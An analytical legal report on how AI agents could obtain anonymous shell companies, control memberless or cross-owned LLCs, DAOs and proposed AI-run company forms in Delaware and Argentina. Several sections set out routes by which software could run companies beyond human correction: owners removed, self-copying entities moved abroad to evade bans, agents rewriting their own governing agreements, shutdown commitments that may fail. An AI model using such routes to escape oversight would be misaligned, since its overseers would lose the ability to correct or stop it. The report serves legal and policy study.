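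The basic version of the email came from a consultant in one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions added a warning sign or an incentive. In some, the consultant worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption. In others, the consultant was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Further versions mentioned the international rules, raised the possibility of penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so a difference in how firms responded to two versions was probably due to what the emails said.

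A firm complied fully if it asked for a notarised or certified copy of a government photo identity document, and partly if it asked for weaker proof, such as an ordinary scan. Among the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. One firm had written that "no information is taken, so none can be given" when explaining its approach to confidentiality in reply to an earlier enquiry.

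The 22% figure combines two samples. Of the firms that replied, 16.5% in the international sample and 41.5% in the US sample asked for no identity documents. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the US sample asked for notarised documents.

### How many firms a customer must try

Findley and colleagues turned these results into a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach before one offered a company without asking for any identification. It is one divided by the share of emails that led to such an offer, so a 5% share gives a count of 20. A higher count means that untraceable companies are harder to get. The calculation includes emails that received no reply, so it makes these companies look harder to get than percentages based only on replies do.

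Overall, the count averaged 12 in the international sample and 10.9 in the US sample, but roughly a third of customers would still have no offer after writing to 12 firms. The results by type of customer were as follows.

| What the email added | International sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (low-risk customer) | 11.5 | 9 |
| Signs of corruption | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 18.5 | 17.4 |
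| A mention of the international rules | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| A mention of enforcement (by the FATF abroad, by the IRS in the US) | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| An offer of extra money | 16.6 | not tested |

Signs of corruption made almost no difference to how easily a customer could get an untraceable company, although firms are supposed to check risky customers more closely. Signs of terrorist financing did make it harder. Telling firms about the rules had little effect, so ignorance was probably not the main reason they broke them. Mentioning the IRS did make American firms more likely to comply, which suggests they paid attention to an enforcer they had reason to fear.

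Offering extra money had a more complicated effect than the researchers' summary implies. It apparently made some firms less careful, as the share of emails that led to a demand for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2%. But firms were no more likely to offer a company without asking for identification, and the rise in the count from 11.5 to 16.6 was not statistically significant.

Differences between countries were larger than most differences between customers, and they contradicted the usual view of tax havens. The count was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in developed countries. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an untraceable company. The UK, Australia and Canada ranked near the bottom, and incorporation services in the United States did worse than firms in every country except Kenya. Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada were among the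 worst US states. Since poor countries did better than rich ones, Findley and colleagues concluded that enforcement can't be very expensive and that rich countries were unwilling to enforce the rules.

The rankings of individual countries are less reliable than the gap between tax havens and developed countries, which is based on far more emails. The rankings include any country with at least 25 approaches, and a country with exactly 25 would have about a one in nine chance of a perfect record even if its firms were no better than the international average.

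### What an email can and cannot test

About half of the international emails and 77% of those in the US sample got no reply. Most of the firms that didn't reply were evidently not screening anyone, so their silence is little evidence that the rules work better than the replies suggest. When the researchers wrote to these firms again under another name and asked only whether they were still in business, more than 90% ignored that email too.

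A more serious limitation is that the researchers didn't buy any companies. A firm that doesn't ask for identification in its first email may still require a passport when the customer tries to pay. Smaller tests suggest that many offers were genuine. In Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (2016), Jason Sharman, one of the three researchers, recalls approaching 54 firms in 2009. He found that getting a company without proving his identity was much easier in the United States and other rich countries than in tax havens. He also describes a radio journalist who set up companies in Belize and Delaware in 2012 and was asked to prove their identity only by the Belize firm.

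The study also provides little evidence about what a customer could do with the company afterwards. The emails didn't test whether the customer could get a tax number or open a bank account, and the same researchers later studied banks in a separate study.

The experiment is nevertheless unusually relevant to AI agents because the customers didn't exist. The firms corresponded with a name and an email address, and many offered to set up a company on that basis. An AI agent could have written the same emails. Sending 12 or 25 enquiries would also be hardly more work for it than sending one, so the tax havens' advantage may matter less when the customer is software than when it is a person with limited patience.

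The figures are more than a decade old, and the law has changed since. In 2022 the FATF tightened its standard, requiring countries to keep a register of beneficial owners or an equally effective alternative. The UK, which did badly in the experiment, now verifies directors itself. US law has changed less. The ENABLERS Act, which would have brought company-formation firms under anti-money-laundering rules, failed in the Senate in 2022, and the national ownership register no longer covers domestic companies. The main new obstacle in the US is that the responsible party for a company's tax number must now be a human being, not another company.

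*Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013), a peer-reviewed article on part of the experiment, found that firms warned about penalties were less likely to reply and less likely to comply with the rules. Inspections work better than a stranger's warning, though. In several countries that license formation firms and audit their records, nearly every firm that offered a company asked for identity documents.

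## Companies with no members

An AI agent that runs an ordinary company can lose control of it at any time, because the owners can rewrite the company's rules, appoint a new manager or take the money out. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that US law allows a company with no owners. If he is right, an agent could run one and nobody inside the company could overrule it.

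### How a founder would create one

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes four steps for creating an LLC with no members. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder then has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as a particular program determines. Next, the founder transfers the program and any hardware it needs to the LLC. Finally, the founder withdraws from the LLC.

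Forming a single-member LLC and giving it property are routine, but handing its decisions to a program depends on what *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, calls the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle". An operating agreement is a contract, and contracts often attach legal consequences to outside facts. A lease, for example, can raise the rent in line with an inflation index without anyone approving each increase. An operating agreement could similarly commit an LLC to buying a server whenever a program produces a certain output. Bayern's premise is that an agreement can go further and adopt everything the program decides as the company's own acts. The program doesn't need to be intelligent, and could even be a written procedure that people carry out by hand, but a court must be able to verify its outputs.

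An agent with no principal has no party to bind when it makes a contract. Here, the program's acts would bind the LLC, which would also own the program.

The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has argued that agreements that defer to algorithms may be too vague to enforce. Bayern answers that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that a founder can make the company's agreement as precise as necessary. This answer seems adequate for a program with fixed rules, such as one that resells cloud storage. An agent built on a language model is a harder case because nobody can tell from the agreement what the agent will decide, although its records could show what it did decide. The agreement would also have to specify whether a newer model counts as the same program.

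Such a company could do business offline. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) repeats Bayern's example of software that runs vending machines by paying people to install and stock them. The company would also have to answer lawsuits, because a court can rule against a defendant who never responds. Bayern suggests that the program could follow a set rule for hiring a lawyer, or the founder could put one on retainer before leaving.

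A person has to start this process, because an agent cannot form or join an LLC. The founder also has to give the company away. Bayern and colleagues imagine a donor who wants to endow a permanent digital archive and trusts software more than future managers. LoPucki lists possible motives that include charity, curiosity, terrorism, and avoiding liability for whatever the program does later.

### The 90-day rule

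The founder's withdrawal is the most disputed step. Many states base their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law from the Uniform Law Commission. Under the act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members.

Bayern argues that an operating agreement can change the 90-day rule. Some rules in LLC acts are defaults, which apply only if the agreement doesn't provide otherwise, and others are mandatory. The uniform act lists its mandatory rules, and the 90-day rule isn't among them. According to the official comment on the 2013 version, the only mandatory grounds for dissolution are those that involve a court or a state agency. So in a state that has adopted the uniform act unchanged, an operating agreement can very probably lengthen the 90 days or remove the limit.

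New York and Delaware have their own LLC acts, which are less helpful to him. In both states, an LLC with no members dissolves unless someone joins within a default period of 180 days in New York or 90 days in Delaware. The operating agreement may set a different period, so a founder might choose 500 years. But the exception protects a company only if a new member eventually joins, so the company's status in the meantime would be doubtful. A court could reasonably read the provision as giving a dead owner's representatives more time to find a successor, rather than as letting the company operate without members permanently.

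Bayern's clearest example is Virginia. The state's LLC act expressly provides for LLCs that have no members when they come into existence, and he finds that it sets no default deadline for replacing the last member if that member leaves.

An LLC doesn't cease to exist as soon as it dissolves. It first has to wind up, which means selling its property, paying its debts and finishing its lawsuits. This can take years, and people who aren't members can manage it. Bayern points out that a program could control this stage too. But a company that is winding up is supposed to close its business, so it would be poorly suited to an agent trying to build up capital.

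### Two companies that own each other

Bayern offers another version to meet the objection that an LLC must have a member. The founder forms two LLCs and is at first the only member of each. Both adopt operating agreements that defer to the program. The founder then makes each LLC a member of the other and withdraws from both, leaving each LLC as the other's only member.

Each company always has a member, because an LLC's member can be another company, as when a parent company owns a subsidiary. The 90-day period therefore never starts. LoPucki calls Bayern's reading of the law on memberless LLCs "questionable", but he accepts the cross-owned pair and thinks founders could probably create one in all or nearly all states.

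Corporate law restricts circular ownership more than LLC law does, because directors could use it to keep themselves in office. For example, a Delaware corporation's majority-owned subsidiary cannot vote the shares it holds in its parent. Bayern notes that LLC acts typically have no such rule, and that the two LLCs wouldn't need to vote anyway, since their agreements leave the decisions to the program.

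The pair has its own weaknesses. If a state dissolved A for not paying its fees, B could eventually lose its only member, and the rule on memberless companies would then apply to B. The arrangement also leaves unclear who could change the program's instructions. A sole member can normally rewrite an LLC's operating agreement, and A's sole member is B, which the program controls. Unless the founder restricted amendments, the program could apparently rewrite the agreement that gives it its powers.

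Bayern also describes LLCs that keep their human members but make them powerless. He imagines 1,000 people, chosen largely at random, who each receive a small payment for joining. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new decision, and 20 have promised in advance to vote no, so no proposal can get more than 980 votes. In a simpler version, four people who support the project could require their own unanimous consent before anyone interferes with the program. A court can dissolve a deadlocked LLC at a member's request, but courts rarely do so.

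An LLC with powerless members is probably the safest version legally, because it always has real members. It is also the least independent of humans, at least when it has only four members, since all four could change their minds. A founder who stayed on as sole member would protect the program even less, since by default that person could rewrite the agreement and take the profits.

### Scherer's objections

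Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI regulation, has made the most detailed case against the memberless LLC, in blog posts from 2017 and in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019). Much of his argument concerns definitions. New York's act defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so he concludes that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves.

Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same act lets an LLC survive for a time without members. This is a good answer to the claim that the company vanishes immediately, but it is weaker evidence that a company can go without members forever, because the definition suggests that legislators thought of the gap as temporary. Delaware also defines an LLC as having one or more members, so the same problem arises there.

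Scherer also argues that only members or managers may run an LLC under the uniform act, so a company with neither would have no lawful management. But the act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that isn't manager-managed. As Bayern points out, a company with no members therefore counts as member-managed. The logic is sound, but the result is odd enough that a court might conclude the drafters never considered the case.

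Some of Scherer's other points are weaker. He took the New York act's use of "him or her" for an LLC's manager as a sign that legislators wanted humans in ultimate control. But companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, and statutes often use personal pronouns for companies. He also quoted a 1934 New York decision under which dissolution extinguishes a corporation completely, but the state's highest court reversed it the following year.

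Scherer doubts that an operating agreement can govern when an LLC must dissolve. The uniform act's list of mandatory rules largely resolves this doubt, but not for New York or Delaware, whose statutes are worded differently.

Scherer and Bayern disagree only about whether an LLC's last owner can leave. Bayern reads Scherer as accepting that a program could control an LLC in practice, and quotes him as seeing no provision that would obviously prevent it. Scherer's arguments about LLCs with no members don't apply if an owner stays and agrees to follow the program.

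### Would a court refuse?

A court might accept that the wording of an LLC act allows a memberless company run by software and still reject the result as absurd. Bayern considers this the real concern behind Scherer's technical points. He replies in part that lawyers once regarded single-owner companies, which are now common, as an abuse of laws meant for groups. Several states also let people form "shelf" LLCs, which have no members until somebody needs a company.

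Shelf LLCs show that an LLC can exist without members. But Bayern acknowledges that they differ from a company run by software, and the difference matters here because a shelf LLC is meant to have an owner eventually.

He also argues that a court would probably consider the question late, when the company might already have bought a house or made millions of small sales, and that undoing these transactions would be unfair to people who had dealt with it honestly. This is a strong argument against cancelling past transactions but a weaker one against closing the company, since a court could let them stand and still order the company to wind up.

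Bayern then asks who would bring the case. Neighbours who discovered that a robot's LLC had bought the house next door might dislike it, he argues, but they would have suffered no legal wrong. He is probably right about neighbours, but others would have better reasons to sue. Under the uniform act, a member who withdraws ordinarily keeps a right to share in any profits the company pays out. Unless the founder gave up this right, the founder's heirs could inherit it and might well ask a court to end an arrangement that never pays them anything. A supplier with an unpaid bill or a state attorney general might also have grounds to challenge the company.

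Finally, he replies that a single favourable state would be enough, because US courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. This seems right for disputes about who runs the company, but the rule doesn't affect federal requirements, such as the one on tax numbers.

Bayern cited no ruling on an LLC that a founder had deliberately left to a program, and he expected firm answers only once such companies existed. His argument and Scherer's are therefore both predictions about what judges would do. Based on the statutes' wording alone, the memberless LLC has a good chance of being upheld under the uniform act and a poorer one in New York or Delaware. The cross-owned pair has a better chance under all three statutes because it doesn't depend on the rule about missing members.

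### LoPucki's algorithmic entities

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, agrees with Bayern that software can control a company, but the prospect alarms him. He argues that software could lawfully control most types of business entity, including corporations. He uses "algorithmic entity" to mean a legal entity in which a program makes the decisions without human participation and humans can no longer modify the program.

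This conflicts with the usual view that a Delaware corporation needs human directors. LoPucki points out that Delaware requires a board of directors "except as may be otherwise provided" in its corporation law or in the company's certificate of incorporation. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate replaced the board with an LLC as manager. Delaware accepted the certificate. He also filed the company's 2016 annual report without naming a director, and in August 2017 the state's website still listed the company as in good standing.

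The test shows that a corporation without directors can register and stay registered. It is weaker evidence that the arrangement is valid, because Delaware's filing office doesn't rule on validity. LoPucki was also behind the company throughout.

LoPucki finds fewer obstacles in partnerships, whose partners can all be companies. Companies that sell shares to the public are much harder for software to control, because investors expect well-known directors and anyone who owns more than 5% of the shares must disclose the holding. He concludes that a program would have to commit securities fraud to control a public company without revealing that it was a program.

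Bayern sees little added danger in any of this, because a program can already do nearly as much with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki disagrees because a collaborator may refuse to do something terrible, and the threat of prison may deter one who would otherwise agree. Collaborators are also harder to multiply than software, which can copy itself and put each copy in charge of a new company.

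Under company law, a human would be needed to found the first company but not later ones. An LLC is itself a legal person, so one that a program already controls could form others. Bayern has compared legal personhood to fire, which anyone who has it can pass on. Each new company would still need a human to be responsible for its tax number, and a bank might refuse it an account.

LoPucki also argues that an algorithmic entity could escape regulation by moving. A company can form a new company elsewhere, transfer its assets to the new company and dissolve. The law of the place where the new company is registered then governs its internal affairs, even if the business stays where it was. In *Centros* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a company formed in the UK, although the company intended to do all its business in Denmark. UK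 companies lost this right after Brexit, but companies from EU countries still have it.

He gives the example of an entity that copies itself into ten jurisdictions, each 90% likely to ban such entities, and says it could expect to survive in one. But one is only the average, and if the ten decisions were independent, there would be about a 35% chance that every jurisdiction adopted the ban. The chance would be higher if governments copied each other's laws, as they often do.

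Moving a company's registration also does little to protect its physical property. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize assets and regulate operations within its territory. Ohio could still seize a house in Columbus after the company that owns it had registered elsewhere. Moving would therefore protect an agent that mainly holds digital assets much better than one that has invested in land or factories.

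He attributes weak regulation to governments competing to register companies. Company fees and taxes supplied about 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004, so the state has a strong reason not to impose unpopular requirements. If one state banned algorithmic entities, founders could register them in another. Bayern, by contrast, has written that legislatures could easily amend their LLC acts if they disliked his scheme.

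LoPucki's argument is convincing for a state acting alone, but Congress can impose the same rule on every state. He thought ownership disclosure was unlikely and cited an estimate that an earlier bill had a 1% chance of becoming law, but Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act less than three years after his article appeared. The Treasury's later exemption for domestic companies suggests he judged the strength of the opposition more accurately than the vote. The tax number rule has lasted longer, and a company cannot avoid it by moving from Delaware to Nevada.

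### England, Germany and Switzerland

European company law is less flexible. LoPucki found that all eight foreign jurisdictions he examined, including the UK, Germany and Switzerland, require a company to have members or shareholders when it is formed. The UK and Switzerland, he found, also prohibit companies from owning each other in a circle. Bayern and colleagues studied the same three European countries in more detail.

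In the UK, an ordinary company must have a human director. Bayern and colleagues therefore look to the limited liability partnership (LLP), which has no board and keeps its internal agreement private. An LLP needs at least two members, and both can be companies. The members could agree that the LLP will act according to a program's output, leaving themselves little to do beyond approving the accounts and official returns. However, any member that is a UK company needs its own human director.

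Both members might also withdraw at the same time. No provision automatically closes an LLP that has lost its members. A member who knowingly carries on the business alone for more than six months can become liable for its debts, but an LLP with no members would have nobody to hold liable. Bayern and colleagues nevertheless expect such an LLP to be unstable. A creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually strike it off because it would have no member to approve its accounts. As of 2017, Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation over either arrangement.

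German lawyers have debated companies without members since 1915. The usual German private company, the GmbH, needs a member when it is formed but can lose its last one later, for instance if the owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. Most scholars think such a GmbH can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. An important reason is that it has nobody to make decisions, which Bayern and colleagues suggest software could do. The director of a GmbH must still be human. Critics have challenged that rule as unconstitutional, but Germany's Constitutional Court upheld a similar provision in 2016.

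The two studies disagree about whether a GmbH's member must be human. Bayern and colleagues say it must, while LoPucki says the member can be another company and that two GmbHs can even own each other. LoPucki's reading fits ordinary practice better, since German business groups routinely include GmbHs owned by other companies. He adds that circular ownership would be easy to notice in Germany because a GmbH's shareholder list is public.

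Swiss corporations and limited liability companies must have both an owner and a human in charge. Swiss law doesn't stop that person from letting software manage the business, but a court might hold them as liable for its decisions as for their own. A shareholder could promise to cover a director's losses, which might make the job easier to fill.

Swiss foundations never have members. A foundation is a fund that someone has dedicated to a purpose, and it may own a business. Bayern and colleagues think a foundation could run an autonomous system that provided a public service, though perhaps not one that operated only for its own sake, because a foundation has to benefit somebody. The Swiss authorities expect a foundation to have at least three human trustees, and a government body supervises it for as long as it exists.

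## Decentralized autonomous organizations and proposed AI-run companies

Unlike a memberless company, a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) may have thousands of owners, but it leaves much of its management to programs on a blockchain. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep synchronized. Several legislatures have given DAOs a legal form, and Delaware and Argentina are considering laws for companies run by AI.

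### How a DAO holds money and votes

A DAO usually keeps its treasury in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out only under conditions written into its code. People join by acquiring the DAO's tokens, often on an exchange, and each token normally carries one vote.

Suppose a DAO has issued a million tokens and a vote counts only if the holders of at least 4% of them take part. Someone proposes paying a developer $50,000. If holders of 30,000 tokens vote yes and holders of 15,000 vote no, the proposal passes, and the smart contract sends the money after a waiting period. The holders of 3% of the tokens have then made the decision for all the holders. In some DAOs, the vote is only a recommendation, and a few people who hold the treasury's keys carry it out.

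A DAO's smart contract checks that a vote comes from an address with tokens, but not who controls the address. An AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet could therefore make proposals, vote and, with enough tokens, control the treasury. But an unregistered DAO may not be a legal person, which makes it difficult to get things that aren't on the blockchain, such as an office lease or a bank account.

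### When token holders may have to pay

Under US law, a general partnership exists whenever two or more persons carry on a business for profit as co-owners, even if they never meant to form one. Each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts. If a DAO is a partnership, someone with 1% of the tokens could in principle have to pay an entire $1 million judgment and then try to recover the other partners' shares from them.

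The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator, sued Ooki DAO in 2022. Ooki DAO ran software that let people trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money. Its founders had first operated the software through an LLC, then handed control to token holders. One founder had told the community that this change would leave regulators with nobody able to comply with their demands. The CFTC's charges included failing to identify customers. In December 2022 a federal judge in California held that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, and that posting the legal papers in the DAO's online chat box and forum counted as proper delivery. Nobody defended the case. In June 2023 the court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

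That judgment was against the DAO alone. But in an earlier settlement with the founders, the CFTC had argued that anyone who voted with their tokens was a member and personally liable. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because this would penalise people for taking part in governance.

Private lawsuits have relied more directly on partnership law. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), customers of the same project sued after a theft of about $55 million, and a federal judge let them proceed with their claim that the token holders were general partners. *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) concerned a DAO whose software pools customers' cryptocurrency to earn rewards. An investor who had lost money on its tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms. The judge held that the alleged facts would make Lido a general partnership and three of the firms partners, because they had allegedly helped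 run it. He dismissed the claim against the fourth, whose alleged role was too small. In both cases the judge had to assume the complaint was true, so neither ruling establishes that a token holder owes anything.

Human investors now have a strong reason to register a DAO or stay out of its decisions. An AI agent, by contrast, cannot be a partner, because partners must be persons. If an agent votes with tokens that belong to its user, the user may be the partner. If agents with no principal held all the tokens, there would be no partnership and probably nobody to sue.

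### What the DAO statutes require

Registration protects the members, because the DAO then owes its own debts. Three US states and the Marshall Islands offer different versions of this.

| Statute | Status | Who must be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (2021) | An LLC with special rules for DAOs | At least one member and a registered agent in the state |
| Wyoming (2024) | A nonprofit association that is a legal person | At least 100 members |
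| Tennessee (2022) | An LLC managed by its members or by a smart contract | Members and a registered agent in the state |
| Utah (2023) | A separate type of entity, the limited liability DAO | An organiser and a registered agent in the state |
| Marshall Islands (2022) | An LLC, which may be for profit or nonprofit | Members, a local registered agent, and identified holders of large voting stakes |

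None of these statutes lets a program be a member. However, a company can fill most of the roles in the table, so the human may be connected to the DAO only through one or more companies. The Marshall Islands checks more than the US states do, requiring anyone with at least a quarter of the voting power to prove their identity. In a DAO with widely distributed tokens, there may be no one with that much voting power.

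Wyoming's 2021 law also dissolves a DAO that approves no proposals and takes no action for a year, so a forgotten organisation shouldn't last indefinitely. The state's nonprofit form requires 100 members, and an AI agent would not count as a member even if it had 100 wallets. But such an association can form without registering, so nobody checks the number of members at that point.

Like any other company, a registered DAO must name a human responsible party to get a US tax number. The DAO statutes therefore remove the danger to members but not the later identity requirements.

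Legislators wrote these laws for programs that count votes and release money. An AI agent built on a language model normally runs on ordinary servers and can at most send instructions to a smart contract. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, draws this distinction between the existing state laws and Delaware's proposal, which would let an AI agent be a company's manager.

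### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

AI agents already manage businesses informally. Quinn describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna has chosen the stock, set prices and hired staff since April 2026. The Delaware General Assembly's proposed *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated 2 June 2026, would give this kind of business its own legal form, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). It combines a company statute with a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can exempt approved businesses from some of its rules.

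An AIC would have one owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager, a position the agent cannot hold in an LLC today. The company would own the property and owe the debts, and the agent would own no property. Under the draft, the agent would count as a "person" only where the text refers to the manager.

#### Who could own one

*Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes the member as "a person or an entity." The proposal's sponsors are Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, a company that builds legal rules into AI systems.

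A human could not apply for an AIC directly during the trial. The draft's sandbox chapter accepts applications only from entities organised under Delaware law, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. The successful applicant must be the AIC's sole member. A human would therefore first have to form an ordinary Delaware company, which is easy. The draft's company chapter defines a member as an individual or one of several types of Delaware entity, but that chapter is "subject in all respects" to the sandbox chapter. Its provisions on individual members, including one for a member's death, would make more sense if Delaware later made the form permanent.

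The draft requires the applicant to name an individual as its point of contact and disclose the criminal convictions of its key personnel. The applicant must also designate an individual to act for it as member, and give that person's contact details to the AIC's registered agent. The registered agent must already serve more than 50 entities that aren't AICs, and must have an officer or manager who is generally present at its Delaware office during business hours. None of these people has to own the business or understand the AI system, although the committee that admits applicants could ask for more.

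The draft also blocks the ways Bayern found to create an ownerless company under LLC law. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, and its operating agreement cannot change that rule. One AIC cannot be the member of another, so two of them cannot own each other. An AIC might still own an ordinary LLC that applied to be the member of another AIC, but the committee would have to approve the application.

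#### Capital and liability

The member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". The company must be able to pay its debts as they fall due, and its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount that the Secretary of State would set. It must also hold at least that minimum in cash or very safe short-term securities.

Suppose the minimum were $100,000 and an AIC had debts of $400,000. It would need more than $500,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or equivalents. If a bad contract reduced its assets to $450,000, the member would have to add more than $50,000. The AIC also couldn't pay its owner a dividend that would take it below the required level.

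The draft's definition of cash covers currency and bank deposits but does not mention cryptocurrency. Together with the definition of cash equivalents, this would probably prevent an AIC from meeting the cash requirement with stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies meant to hold a steady value. Mark Cuban, an American investor, had suggested that a state let anyone incorporate with an AI agent and stablecoins, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Under Delaware's version, the company would in practice need a bank or a broker, and so would be subject to their identity checks.

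In return for the capital, the member gets protection from the company's debts. An LLC's owner already has similar protection, but a court can set it aside if the company was merely the owner's instrument. The draft rules out that argument, and claims based on agency law, if the AIC was adequately capitalized when the harm occurred. The member would still be liable for using the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, and for allowing business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

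The draft is less clear about what happens if an adequately capitalized AIC causes $5 million of damage and has only $500,000. Under one provision, the member doesn't owe the company's debts. Another requires the member to contribute whatever is needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and lets a creditor enforce that duty. Read literally, the second provision would let the injured party make the member pay the remaining $4.5 million. A court would probably hesitate to read it so broadly, because that would remove most of the protection the first provision gives. Legislators should settle this before passing the bill, since the main dispute about the bill is how much members should pay.

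#### Records, knowledge and switching off

The agent must document every action in a signed record. The owner must keep the business's records for at least two years after leaving the trial and show them to the Secretary of State on request. These records include all of the agent's inputs and outputs, so investigators could see much more than they can in most human-run companies. The draft exempts records submitted to the state from Delaware's freedom of information law, so the public would see much less than investigators.

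These records would help courts determine state of mind, a problem that troubled the judges in *Quoine*. Under the draft, a court would presume that the agent and the company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended its actions and any consequences a prudent human would have foreseen. The court would no longer have to ask what a programmer was thinking years earlier. The presumption about knowledge could be severe, because a language model may be able to derive many facts that never affected its decision.

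Applicants must swear that they can terminate the agent at the end of the trial, or earlier if the state suspends them. They must also describe how they would stop unauthorized activity in an emergency. The draft doesn't say how anyone would test this ability, and a sworn statement is weak evidence that an applicant could shut down an agent that had copied itself elsewhere.

The owner can also retrain or replace the agent, or dissolve the company. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction, but the draft allows only the member to start a lawsuit in the company's name. An agent that wanted lasting capital would therefore be less secure in an AIC than in the memberless LLC that Bayern describes.

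#### Admission and time limits

A committee with ten voting members would decide who gets an AIC. The Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission would each serve or send a deputy. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with AI experience, and the Secretary of State would appoint the last two members. Four legislators would attend without voting. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, and nobody could appeal its decision.

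The committee must be satisfied that the applicant understands its own system and can monitor and stop it, which is more than Delaware requires of anyone forming an LLC. But the Secretary of State, who would chair the committee, run the trial and set the minimum capital, is also responsible for a business registry that earns the state a great deal of money.

An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking. For this exclusion, the draft refers to a section of Delaware's corporation law about taking deposits and issuing notes to circulate as money. That is narrower than the exclusion of financial services described in Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). An AIC could therefore apply to trade securities or invest in property, subject to the licences those businesses need.

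It could not deal with consumers during the trial because it could test its business only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity. It would have to tell each counterparty who its owner is, when the test will end, that Delaware doesn't endorse it, and where to complain.

The trial would last 30 months and each test no more than 24. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. The Secretary of State could suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken the law or gone beyond its approved purpose. These limits override the "perpetual duration" that the company chapter gives an AIC. An agent that bought a building through an AIC might have to sell it, or leave it to the owner, within about two years.

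### The bill before the January 2027 session

Delaware's proposal drew attention from Congress before it reached the state's own legislature. James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October 2026, the date given in TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He was concerned that the proposed company form could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He also warned of "regulatory capture", in which established firms use rules to keep out competitors.

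According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, Comer set a deadline of 9 November for documents going back to 1 January 2025, including conversations with consultants and "internal AI chat logs". WHYY also reports that a lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger drafted the bill. The firm answered that practising lawyers have always helped develop the state's company law and that legislators make the decisions.

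Meyer questioned the timing, five days before an election, and said the state would wait for the politics to calm down. Delaware Public Media found that the state had paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September. The company could gain far more than that from helping to set the rules for a new industry.

State legislators are divided. Frank Burns, a Democrat, told Delaware Public Media that the liability protection would encourage people to use riskier models. He also warned that Congress might respond by taking over corporate law, which would threaten Delaware's whole registration business. Krista Griffith, a Democrat on the subcommittee that worked on the bill, defended its safeguards, including the ban on dealing with the public. She also said a lawyer would review the agent's logs, although the June text doesn't require this.

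Griffith said at the end of October that the state's AI Commission still had questions and hadn't sent the draft to the governor or the legislature. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced the draft. The legislature returns in January 2027, and the bill would then need votes from three-fifths of all members in each chamber because it imposes a tax and fees. Comer's inquiry may not continue in its present form. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the House in November, so a Democratic chair will decide whether to pursue the inquiry.

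### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent its bill to Congress on 29 May 2026, as part of a wider reform of company law. The bill would create a type of company called an "automated company", which would have to declare in its charter that it is automated, include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and pay for harm that its AI systems cause.

Accounts differ on whether such a company could operate without humans. Perfil titled its 2026 article *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* ("companies without humans"), and Milei called them non-human corporations. Arbel and colleagues describe the companies as run entirely by AI agents. But CNA reported on 3 July that corporate lawyers who had considered the proposal said an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee it. Administrators could use AI to make decisions but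 would remain responsible for supervising the results.

CNA's account is more specific about the company's management, and Diego Duprat, a law professor who co-wrote the bill, compared automated companies to supermarkets without cashiers. His comparison fits a business with no human employees much better than one with nobody in charge. If that reading is right, an Argentine automated company would need a human in a role that Delaware's AIC gives to software. Delaware's version would then be more radical, although Milei's received more attention for doing without people.

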